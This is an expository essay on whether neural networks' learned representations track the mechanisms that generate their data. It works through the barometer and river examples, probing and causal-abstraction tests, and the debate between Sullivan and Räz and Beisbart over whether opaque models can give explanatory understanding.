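# Do the learned representations of neural networks track the mechanisms that generate data?

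## Networks, learned representations and the processes that generate data

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs agree with recorded examples. Scientists now rely on such networks in many fields, including weather forecasting, medical imaging and quantum chemistry (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). King's most prominent example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King notes that networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that science has traditionally favoured.

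Some process generates the data on which a network trains. Proteins fold because of forces between atoms, and storms form because of conditions in the atmosphere. A trained network may have internal states that correspond to these causes, or it may reach the right answers in a different way. If its states do correspond to the causes, people might be able to understand the causes by studying the network.

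### How a deep network works

A network consists of simple computing units in successive layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last holds the prediction. The layers in between are the hidden layers, and a network with many layers is "deep". Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight (a number attached to that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

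output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

A common choice for g leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With inputs 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 2 and so is the output. With inputs 1 and 4 and the same weights, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. A unit's output is called its activation. Without g, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

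Training sets the network's weights. In a standard exercise, a network learns to classify handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image and outputs ten numbers, one for its confidence in each digit. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the correct label. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output error to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds of this on small batches of examples, the network can classify images it wasn't trained on.

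Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast neural networks with older, rule-based programs. The creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, whereas the creators of a network specify only how it learns. The loss depends on the network's outputs alone, so training rewards the network for correctly representing how the data came about only to the extent that this improves its predictions.

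Each hidden layer of a neural network responds to an input with a pattern of activations, which is a list of numbers. That pattern is the network's learned representation of the input. LeCun and colleagues, quoted in Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), define deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". In a network that classifies images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes each input as a point in a high-dimensional space. The layers move these points around until, near the end of the network, a flat boundary can separate one class from another.

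Some of these patterns are surprising. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its makers found that the activation of a single unit predicted very well whether the reviewer liked the product.

### What produces the data

A data-generating mechanism has three parts: states that are usually hidden from the observer, rules by which those states change, and a process that turns them into observations. For the handwritten digits, the hidden state is the writer's intention to draw a particular digit, such as a seven. The rules cover whatever happens between the intention and the pen stroke, and the scanner turns the ink into pixels. Li and colleagues use notation that separates the world W, an observation function that produces data X from W, and a network that maps X to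 an output. They concede that nobody could write down W exactly for the digits. Part of it is still known, because each writer was aiming at one of ten digits.

In other cases, researchers know the full mechanism. A board game has explicit rules, and a simulator runs the code its programmers wrote. These cases are artificial, but they let researchers compare a network's internal states with the known mechanism.

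Physics offers the most complete description of a mechanism, a set of differential equations that determine how a system's state changes over time. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call this the gold standard because the equations can be used to predict how a system will behave both when left alone and when someone intervenes. The equations need not describe the system's smallest parts. For a weather forecast, air pressure is more useful than the motions of the countless molecules it summarizes. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) uses a more abstract scheme, in which hidden variables produce the observed data. On that account, understanding the process roughly means recovering the hidden variables from the observations.

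### The barometer and the storm

A falling barometer often comes before a storm but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. We can use invented numbers to show what a network could and could not learn from it.

Suppose that air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. On a low-pressure day, the barometer's needle falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.8. On any other day, each happens with probability 0.1. Given the pressure, the needle's fall and the storm are independent.

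The needle then falls on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 of all days. A fall is followed by a storm on 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223 of all days. The probability of a storm given a fallen needle is therefore 0.223 / 0.34, or about 0.66. With a steady needle it is about 0.13. A network trained on enough records of needles and storms will learn these two probabilities, which are the right ones to use when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

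Now someone opens the case and pushes the needle down. The needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure, so the probability of a storm is its overall rate, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The network still receives "needle down" as its input and returns 0.66. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes such an intervention as breaking the arrow from cause to effect, and gives a parallel example. A potassium deficiency makes a woman likely to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she happens to eat a banana, but only 0.26 if she eats one as a deliberate intervention.

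More records of the same kind would not help the network, because quite different mechanisms could have produced them. The table compares three such mechanisms, each adjusted to give exactly the same frequencies of needles and storms.

| Mechanism | Chance of a storm after the needle falls by itself | Chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle down | Chance of a fallen needle after someone brings on a storm |
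|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure moves the needle and brings the storm | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| The needle brings the storm | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| The storm moves the needle | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Two of these are absurd, but recognizing that requires outside knowledge. If the records included times, they would be evidence against the storm as the cause, but not against the needle. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point with storks and babies. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else might increase both, and all three structures can produce the same statistics.

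Adding the pressure to the records rules out some causal structures but leaves more than one. On a low-pressure day the chance of a storm is 0.8 whatever the needle does, so the needle cannot be acting on the storm directly. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who first worked out this kind of reasoning, would say that the pressure "screens off" the needle from the storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw that two structures typically produce this pattern. The pressure could be a common cause of the needle's movement and the storm, or there could be a chain in which the needle alters the pressure and the pressure brings the storm. With suitable probabilities, the chain reproduces every frequency in the enlarged records. If the chain were the true structure, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.66.

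A network could therefore capture three different things. The first is the distribution of the data, which is how often each combination occurs. For example, the needle is down with a storm on 22.3 per cent of days and down without one on 11.7 per cent. The second is the input-output function, which gives the chance of a storm as 0.66 when the needle has fallen and 0.13 when it is steady. Dividing the frequencies in the distribution gives the function, but the function doesn't include how often the needle falls. The third is the mechanism, in which pressure drives both the needle and the storms. The distribution includes the figure of 0.31 as the overall rate of storms, but it doesn't show that this is also the chance of a storm when someone pushes the needle.

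Schölkopf and colleagues rank kinds of model along these lines. A purely statistical model can be learned from data alone and predicts well as long as conditions stay the same. A mechanistic model also predicts well when conditions change and gives physical insight, but their table has a question mark for whether it can be learned from data.

Even a program that predicts perfectly may not represent the process that generates the data. Li and colleagues point out that one could write a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a long table. A second program might keep track of nine squares and update them after each move. The two programs would always give the same answers, but only the second has anything inside it that corresponds to the board.

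### Three meanings of "representation"

Saying that the second program "represents" the board is ambiguous, because the word has at least three uses. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), these uses developed independently in different disciplines. Suppose a network reads a barometer, a thermometer and a wind gauge, and the activation of one hidden unit rises whenever the pressure drops.

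Machine learning researchers already call that activation a representation, along with every other pattern in the hidden layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticizes the field for applying the term to essentially anything causally between input and output. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues are more tolerant of this broad sense, which requires only that a state carry information about something. They accept that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is.

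For philosophers of mind, a representation must also have content, which means that it is about something and so can be wrong. Suppose the needle sticks, and the hidden unit becomes active on a fine day. Either the unit has misrepresented the pressure, or it has correctly represented the position of the needle. We cannot tell which from the unit's correlations, because it correlates with both. Landau and Keren trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. One influential reply is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish between states that only carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. A state may hold useful information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour.

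In the philosophy of science, the representation is the whole model, and scientists are its users. An engineer, for example, can reason about a bridge by using a scale model of it. Kieval calls this surrogative inference, and calls a model that allows it a scientific representation. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns that people confuse the machine-learning sense of "representation" with this one. They hear that a network has "learned representations" and conclude that its parts stand for parts of the world.

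A learned representation, in the plain sense of an activation pattern, does not necessarily track the mechanism that generated the data. It does so only if the network's internal states vary with the parts of the mechanism and the network uses those states in the corresponding way, which requires separate tests.

### Understanding a network and understanding the world with it

A trained network also has a mechanism, the arithmetic that its weights carry out. This is distinct from the mechanism that generates the data, just as a barometer is distinct from the weather. Someone can understand one without the other. For example, a user could fully understand a program that stores 0.66 for a fallen barometer needle and 0.13 for a steady one without learning that air has pressure. Whether people can come to understand the world through a network whose workings they cannot follow is much more contentious.

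Most networks are of this second, opaque kind. Every weight can be inspected, but there may be billions of them. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two questions that experts cannot answer by inspecting a network: why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and how its weights arose from the training data. He attributes the first problem to the network's size, and notes that training is often extremely sensitive to the order of the examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also treats the learning process as a source of opacity, in addition to the finished function.

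Interpretability research tries to reduce this opacity. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand a model's inner workings and how it reaches its predictions. Some methods relate a model's output to its input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other methods decode quantities from the network's activations, or change the activations to see how the prediction changes. Duede calls an interpretation model-directed if it concerns how the network arrives at its outputs, and world-directed if it concerns the system that the data describe. A successful model-directed interpretation might help with a world-directed one, but moving from one to the other requires an argument.

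Scientists usually want explanatory understanding, which means knowing why something happens as well as that it does. There are four competing views on whether neural networks can provide it. Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, and that the network's opacity matters much less. A more sceptical view is that networks predict but do not explain, because scientists cannot interpret a network's parts as parts of the world. Many interpretability researchers are more hopeful, and expect that examining a network's internals can reveal which mechanism it has learned. Others, including Schölkopf and colleagues and Kieval, focus on what goes into the learning, whether assumptions about the subject or data from interventions. A proof that observations alone can leave the hidden causes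 undetermined supports their position.

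## What would count as tracking a mechanism

Whether a network tracks a mechanism depends on what tracking requires. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have proposed requirements of very different strength, and a network can meet the weak ones while failing the strong ones. Of the six relevant here, three come from theories of representation, two from theories of mechanism and one from theories of explanation.

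An invented river can illustrate most of them. Streams A and B meet in the hills, and stream C joins them lower down, before the river passes a town. If the streams carry x, y and z cubic metres of water per second, the middle stretch between the two junctions carries x + y, and the river at the town carries x + y + z. A network learns to predict the flow at the town from x, y and z. Its training data include no measurements from the middle stretch.

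### Representation: information, use and error

At a minimum, the network's internal activity should carry information about the relevant part of the mechanism, such as the flow in the middle stretch. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict the chosen quantity from the network's activations. They keep the network fixed while they train the probe, then score the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), for instance, uses linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, to read a player's vertical position, velocity and rotation angle from a network's hidden state.

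For a numerical quantity, a common score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose the middle stretch carries 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four days. The mean is 5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that predicts the mean, 5, every day scores 0.

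Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects probes to information theory. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below that remaining uncertainty. A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry information about Z, but a high error doesn't show that they lack it, because a better probe might find it.

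Even an excellent score may reveal little about the network. In the river example, a linear probe could read x + y straight from the inputs. Li and colleagues therefore count a state as "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot find it in the input data. This excludes more than one might expect, because a theorem by Floris Takens shows that a long enough run of readings from a single sensor usually contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system's state. For a system with n dimensions, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough. A network that appears to have worked out the hidden state may only have preserved what was already in the readings. Li and colleagues also check the output, since a network trained to report a state can be expected to contain it.

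A state can also pass these checks without affecting the output. If a hidden unit held x + y exactly but its outgoing connection had a weight of zero, a probe would still score a perfect 1. Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a simple network with this defect in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to show that probes cannot measure causal properties.

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers need to intervene inside it, changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In a network trained on Amazon reviews, one unit predicted whether a reviewer liked the product. When researchers fixed this unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. Li and colleagues point out that the unit affects the tone but does not generally determine the next character.

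Interventions can mislead too, because the same activations usually carry information about many things. Harding therefore requires an intervention to weaken every plausible probe for the chosen property while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must also get worse in the expected way. For example, a language model choosing the verb after "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was", the intervention has probably disturbed something else. Nobody can check every probe and every property, so Harding presents this as an ideal that real experiments approximate to varying degrees.

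A representation in the philosophers' sense must also be capable of error, and carrying information isn't enough for that. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there really is one. Using something as a source of information doesn't make it capable of error either. If a walker touches a warm rock and concludes that the sun has been shining, when in fact a campfire heated it, the error is in the walker's conclusion, not in the rock. But a thermometer can be wrong, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the natural explanation that a thermometer has the function of representing temperature and a rock does not.

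Dretske argues that an animal's internal state can get such a function through learning. The state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and indicating that becomes its function. Ruth Millikan looks at the "consumer", the part of the system that acts on the state. On her account, the state's content is roughly the condition that has to hold for the consumer to succeed in its normal way. For Nicholas Shea, internal states must stand in relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlations, and must interact in processes that serve some task, which natural selection or learning can establish. All three accounts extend fairly naturally to hidden units in trained networks, since training strengthens a connection when doing so lowers the loss.

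The stuck barometer made a hidden unit active on a fine day. The later layers use that unit to forecast storms, and they normally succeed because low pressure brings storms. On Millikan's account, the unit therefore represents low pressure, and on the fine day it does so wrongly. Harding proposes testing such cases by shifting the activation towards the value it would have if it were correct, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output improves. Here, the false storm warning would disappear.

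The experiment alone doesn't settle the matter. Harding notes that some theorists, following Karen Neander, would usually deny that an uncooperative environment can produce a misrepresentation. They might say the unit correctly represents the needle. *Representation in large language models* leaves error off its list of criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That may be reasonable for someone who only wants to find representations. But tracking a mechanism requires states that correspond to the causes of storms, so a state that corresponds only to the instrument would not be enough.

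### Mechanism: organisation and response to change

Two networks could predict the flow at the town perfectly while working differently. The "x + y network" adds x and y first and then adds z. The "y + z network" adds y and z first and then adds x. Both of the y + z network's hidden states carry information, affect the output and can be wrong if a gauge jams. If the three streams vary independently and by equal amounts, a linear probe can recover the flow in the middle stretch from these two states with an R² of 0.75. But the water from B and C never flows together without water from A, so the y + z state doesn't match the flow anywhere in the river, and neither hidden state matches the flow in the middle stretch.

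It gets the organisation of the mechanism wrong. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza reviews definitions of mechanism by philosophers known as the new mechanists. For Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions. Entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities produce change. In the river, the entities include the streams and channels, the activities are flowing and merging, and the order of the two junctions is part of the organisation.

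On this basis, David Kaplan and Craver require the variables in a mechanistic model to correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. A model that reproduces the behaviour without the causal structure is merely descriptive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast. By this standard, the y + z network only describes the river. A mechanistic model doesn't have to capture every detail, however. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and Williams and colleagues argue that no single level is the correct one.

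The formal version of this demand is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. It compares a detailed system L, here the network, with a simpler model H, here the river with its two junctions. A translation τ converts the network's activations into values of the river's variables. A second translation, ω, converts each intervention on the network into one on the river model. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

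τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

"Run" stands for the values a system has when it finishes computing. On the left, researchers intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first, then run the simpler model with the translated intervention. Both sides must always give the same result.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the test with a network that adds three numbers, which has the same structure as the river. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. They also run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the state that they believe holds the sum of the first two numbers. They then copy this state into the first run, which is called an interchange intervention. If they are right about the state, it now holds 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The corresponding change in the river model sets the middle stretch to 9 while stream C still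 brings 3.

The equality has to hold for all pairs of inputs, because a single swap can succeed by coincidence. Suppose that the researchers are studying the y + z network and transplant its y + z state by mistake. That state would hold 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. The mistake shows up if the second set of inputs is 4, 5 and 9. The hypothesis still predicts 12, but the y + z network returns 1 + 14 = 15. Large networks seldom match on every pair, and researchers often report the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the test to GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it adds three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper tries each possible order of addition and uses the task to illustrate matches that are only partly faithful.

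Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested networks on data whose mechanism they knew. Each example was a pair of sentences, and an algorithm had labelled the second as following from the first, contradicting it or neither. Two networks got over 99 per cent of the training examples right. On new examples, a network based on the language model BERT scored 88 per cent and a simpler network 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network had partly reproduced the causal structure of the labelling algorithm, while the simpler one had not. This suggests that sharing the algorithm's causal structure helped with new examples, but the study compared only two networks, which also differed in design and in how much text they had learned from beforehand.

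The matching states can be directions in a hidden layer rather than individual units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, "same" or "different". No group of units matched the intermediate steps of the obvious algorithm, and the researchers found a match only after they rotated the layer's coordinates so that each step corresponded to a direction. Deciding how much translation to allow is difficult, because the test can become trivial if there are no limits.

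A successful test shows that the network matches H, a model that somebody wrote down. In the sentence experiment, researchers knew that H was the true mechanism because an algorithm had produced the labels. For storms or proteins, they need separate evidence that H describes the real mechanism.

Researchers can also look for matching states without examining a network's internals. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a network adapts to new tasks in which the correct output depends only on the state of a proposed world model. For the river, the new task might be to predict whether people can wade across the middle stretch. Flows of 1 and 3 in streams A and B give the same answer as flows of 2 and 2, because both total 4. After a few examples of the task, a network that had learned the right state should make the same prediction for both.

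So far, every intervention has been on the network. A stricter requirement is that the network respond correctly when something changes in the world. Suppose engineers divert half the water from the middle stretch. With stream flows of 1, 2 and 3, the town now receives 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Both networks still output 6 because no input represents the diversion, so this is hardly a fair test. Researchers have to supply the change, either as an input or by altering the corresponding internal state. If they halve the x + y state of the x + y network, it outputs 4.5, the correct amount. The y + z network has no corresponding state. Its hidden layer contains x and y + z, and researchers can't remove half of y from that sum without knowing y separately.

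Matching organisation makes the right response possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the middle stretch overflows its banks above 10 cubic metres per second, which never happened while the data were being collected. The x + y network could pass every swap based on recorded flows and still predict far too much water at the town when a reservoir on stream A releases 12 cubic metres per second. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly warn that in real networks, a state that researchers locate using a narrow set of inputs may play its role only for those inputs. Researchers therefore need to compare a network's predictions with what happens after actual changes, in the world or in a simulator, including changes outside the range of the training data. No model would predict correctly after every conceivable change, so a claim that a network tracks a mechanism should specify the range over which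 it holds.

### Explanation: what people must be able to do

A network could pass all of these tests and so track the river, but if the town's engineers can see only its forecasts, they may still have no idea why the town floods. The five requirements so far concern the relation between a network and the world. Explanatory understanding is something people have, so it needs a separate requirement.

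Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, draws together what several philosophical accounts of understanding have in common. The result resembles the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. To understand why something happened, a person needs:

- an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to a statement of what happened, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and contains nothing irrelevant;
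- correctness, in that the explanation is true or at least fits the central data;
- acceptance of the explanation;
- the ability to draw inferences from it;
- justification for accepting it.

Two of Beisbart's main sources are Henk de Regt and Alison Hills. De Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation based on an intelligible theory, and that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can work out its consequences without exact calculation. Hills lists six abilities that people have when they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation of it, give one in their own words, infer the phenomenon from the explanation, and infer the explanation from the phenomenon. They can also make both inferences in similar cases. For example, an engineer who understands why the town flooded should be able to say what would have happened if half the water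 in the middle stretch had gone elsewhere. Hills's list is useful because researchers can test people's understanding by asking them such questions.

Justification is the most debatable of the five conditions. De Regt doesn't discuss it, and Hills denies that understanding requires knowledge of the explanation. Beisbart includes it because it would be odd to require people to accept an explanation without any reason to.

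Opening the server might not help. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that knowing all the low-level causal facts about a network doesn't convey the principles behind its behaviour. An intelligible account of the network can also be wrong about the world. Engineers who worked out how the y + z network operates would have a simple account in which B and C merge before A joins them. It would predict every flow at the town, but the actual river has a different layout, so it would be a how-possibly explanation, an account of a river that could have produced the data.

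Engineers might also have good reason to believe that a network contains the correct explanation without being able to state it. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing which house to go to. Because the engineers cannot use the explanation, they lack the inferential abilities that understanding requires.

| Requirement | Test | A case that passes but fails the next requirement |
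|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe on the activations and score it on new examples | A unit holds x + y, but its outgoing weight is zero |
| Use | Change the activations and check the output | A walker judges the weather from a warm rock |
| Possibility of error | Correct the state and see whether the output improves | The y + z network |
| Matching organisation | Swap states between runs and compare the results with a simpler model | The x + y network, when the middle stretch overflows |
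| Correct response to change | Compare predictions with outcomes after a change in the world | An accurate network whose users see only its forecasts |
| Explanatory understanding | Ask people to explain the phenomenon and similar cases | |

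## The view that opacity is no obstacle when evidence links the model to the world

Sullivan holds that the main limit on understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She disagrees with the many philosophers of science who hold that simple models provide more understanding than complicated ones. They reason that people can see how a simple model works and use it to figure out what would happen under other conditions, so a scientist who picks a deep network over a simple model gains accuracy but gives up understanding.

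### Factorials and segregated cities

Her argument starts with a case in which ignorance about a program is harmless. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program turns the factorial of 4 into 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1, before it multiplies anything. An iterative program keeps a running product instead. If a climate model needs factorials, climate scientists can use the model to explain a weather pattern without knowing which program it contains, because both give the same answers.

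Sullivan calls this an implementation black box because people know what part of a program does but not how it does it. The details can matter for concerns about the program rather than the climate. For instance, someone who wants to check the calculation halfway through should choose the iterative program.

Her next example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which uses coins on a checkerboard. Two types of coin stand for people of two races, and empty squares stand for vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if at least three match it. By the time the moves stop, the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed in a neighbourhood where most of the others were of the opposite type.

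Here too, most of the implementation makes no difference. People can run the model in any programming language or on a Go board, and they don't need to follow the path of any particular coin. The model still gives them a how-possibly explanation of segregation, by showing how it could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism.

To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also need evidence that people have the preferences Schelling's model assumes and that these preferences influence where they move. According to Sullivan, nobody tested this until many years after Schelling published the model, when W. A. V. Clark found some limited support for it in the early 1990s. If the evidence had shown instead that institutional racism was responsible for all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, though it would have been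 the same model and just as easy to follow. Even with supporting evidence, the model is useful because it shows why a population with these preferences tends to become segregated.

Sullivan makes one exception, for total opacity. If people knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, they could hardly use it to explain anything. Her thesis therefore depends on whether deep networks are that opaque. She thinks they are more like a model with a few hidden details. The people who build a network choose its design, know how training adjusts the weights and test the result on new data. They can also use saliency maps to see whether the network relies on something irrelevant, such as snow in the background when it sorts photographs of dogs and wolves.

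### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque, to separate the effects of opacity from those of link uncertainty. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one of them, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested it on 76,214 patients, using records from 1980 to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would newly diagnose in 2014. The network improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent and did well even on schizophrenia, which physicians find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

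Deep Patient was poor at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record doesn't distinguish people who will develop the disease from those who won't. This suggests that the network's other predictions depend partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. A doctor who orders a test may already suspect a disease, so the order can help predict a diagnosis, but it doesn't cause the disease. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient can't yet explain why people develop these diseases. It can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in clinical trials or long-term studies.

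Sullivan's second example is a network that Andre Esteva and colleagues trained to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin. They reported in 2017 that it did so better than dermatologists. Sullivan considers it much better linked to its subject than Deep Patient, because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of moles with melanoma. She thinks physicians can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and to explain this to the patient. Because the training images showed mainly white skin, the network is unreliable for other skin tones, and any understanding it provides is limited in the same way.

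The evidence linking model to world is weakest for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained to infer sexual orientation from faces. They used photographs of white Americans from dating websites where users had stated their orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, the network correctly told them apart in 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that hormone exposure before birth influences sexual orientation, because the theory predicts differences in facial features. But they also noted that the network responded to grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, neither of which comes from prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that existing research counts against the theory, and that the study treated orientation as fixed and binary.

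She argues that because the three networks are equally opaque, something else must explain why people can understand more with some than with others. This is a good argument that links matter, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because none of the networks she compares is less opaque than the others.

Sullivan also asks different questions about the models she compares. For Deep Patient and the face classifier, she asks what causes a disease or a sexual orientation, but for the melanoma classifier she asks why a doctor should remove a mole. If she had asked why melanoma develops, the classifier would have done no better than Deep Patient. Dermatologists could also answer much of the question about removing moles before anyone trained the network.

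### Whether a network is like a factorial

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022. They reject her claim that people can use networks to understand phenomena without understanding the networks better than they do now, but they don't dispute her claim that a model needs a suitable link to the world.

One of their objections is that a factorial is a known function. A short rule gives the correct output for every input, so a scientist who can't see the code still knows what it computes. No such rule exists for recognising handwritten digits. Even if each of an image's 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection has correct labels for only 70,000. The trained network computes its own function, but that function is extremely complex, and researchers sometimes can't predict how a slight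 change to an image will affect the output.

Sullivan gives a partial answer in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, her reply to a different pair of critics. She requires people to know an algorithm's general goal, but not how the algorithm achieves it. The goal of a digit classifier is clear, but knowing a model's goal contributes little to explanation. A doctor can know that Deep Patient's goal is to predict schizophrenia without knowing anything about what schizophrenia depends on.

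Räz and Beisbart see a similar problem with the comparison to Schelling's model. Schelling chose its rules, and scientists can reason with the simple story they express, in which people tend to leave when their group is clearly in the minority. In a network, the equivalent of Schelling's rule lies in the learned weights, and nobody can state it. Knowing the training method doesn't supply it, because much the same method produced the melanoma classifier and the face classifier. Sullivan anticipates this point and replies that Schelling's rule is general too, since it could apply to any kind of clustering. But Schelling's rule includes a possible cause that researchers can look for in a city, a preference about neighbours, while the rule for adjusting a network's weights includes nothing about disease.

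Saliency maps don't help as much as Sullivan hopes either. Each map shows how small changes to a single image would affect the output, and a very similar image may have a different map. Räz and Beisbart also cite tests by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who reasoned that a network's saliency maps should change if someone scrambles its weights or training data. Some widely used methods failed these tests. A strange map can reveal a fault, as with the snow and the wolves, but a network may still be faulty when its maps look sensible.

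Räz and Beisbart's broadest objection concerns what Sullivan means by understanding. She credits networks with predicting accurately, giving how-possibly explanations and suggesting research. Räz and Beisbart agree that these achievements are valuable, but think they fall well short of explaining why something happens. They also question whether Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation at all. Sullivan says it shows how one model can predict many diseases, but this is only a fact about prediction, whereas Schelling's model identifies a possible cause of segregation.

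Räz and Beisbart do accept that networks can provide "objectual" understanding, which means knowing about a subject and how the things in it are connected, even if those connections are only probabilistic. For example, someone might learn from Deep Patient that two diseases often occur in the same people. Räz and Beisbart find Sullivan's thesis much more plausible for this weaker kind of understanding. Beisbart has since argued more broadly that networks predict without explaining.

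### The asthma patients

Opacity and link uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, as in a case Sullivan (2022) describes in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were at very low risk. They were at low risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing and decided against using it.

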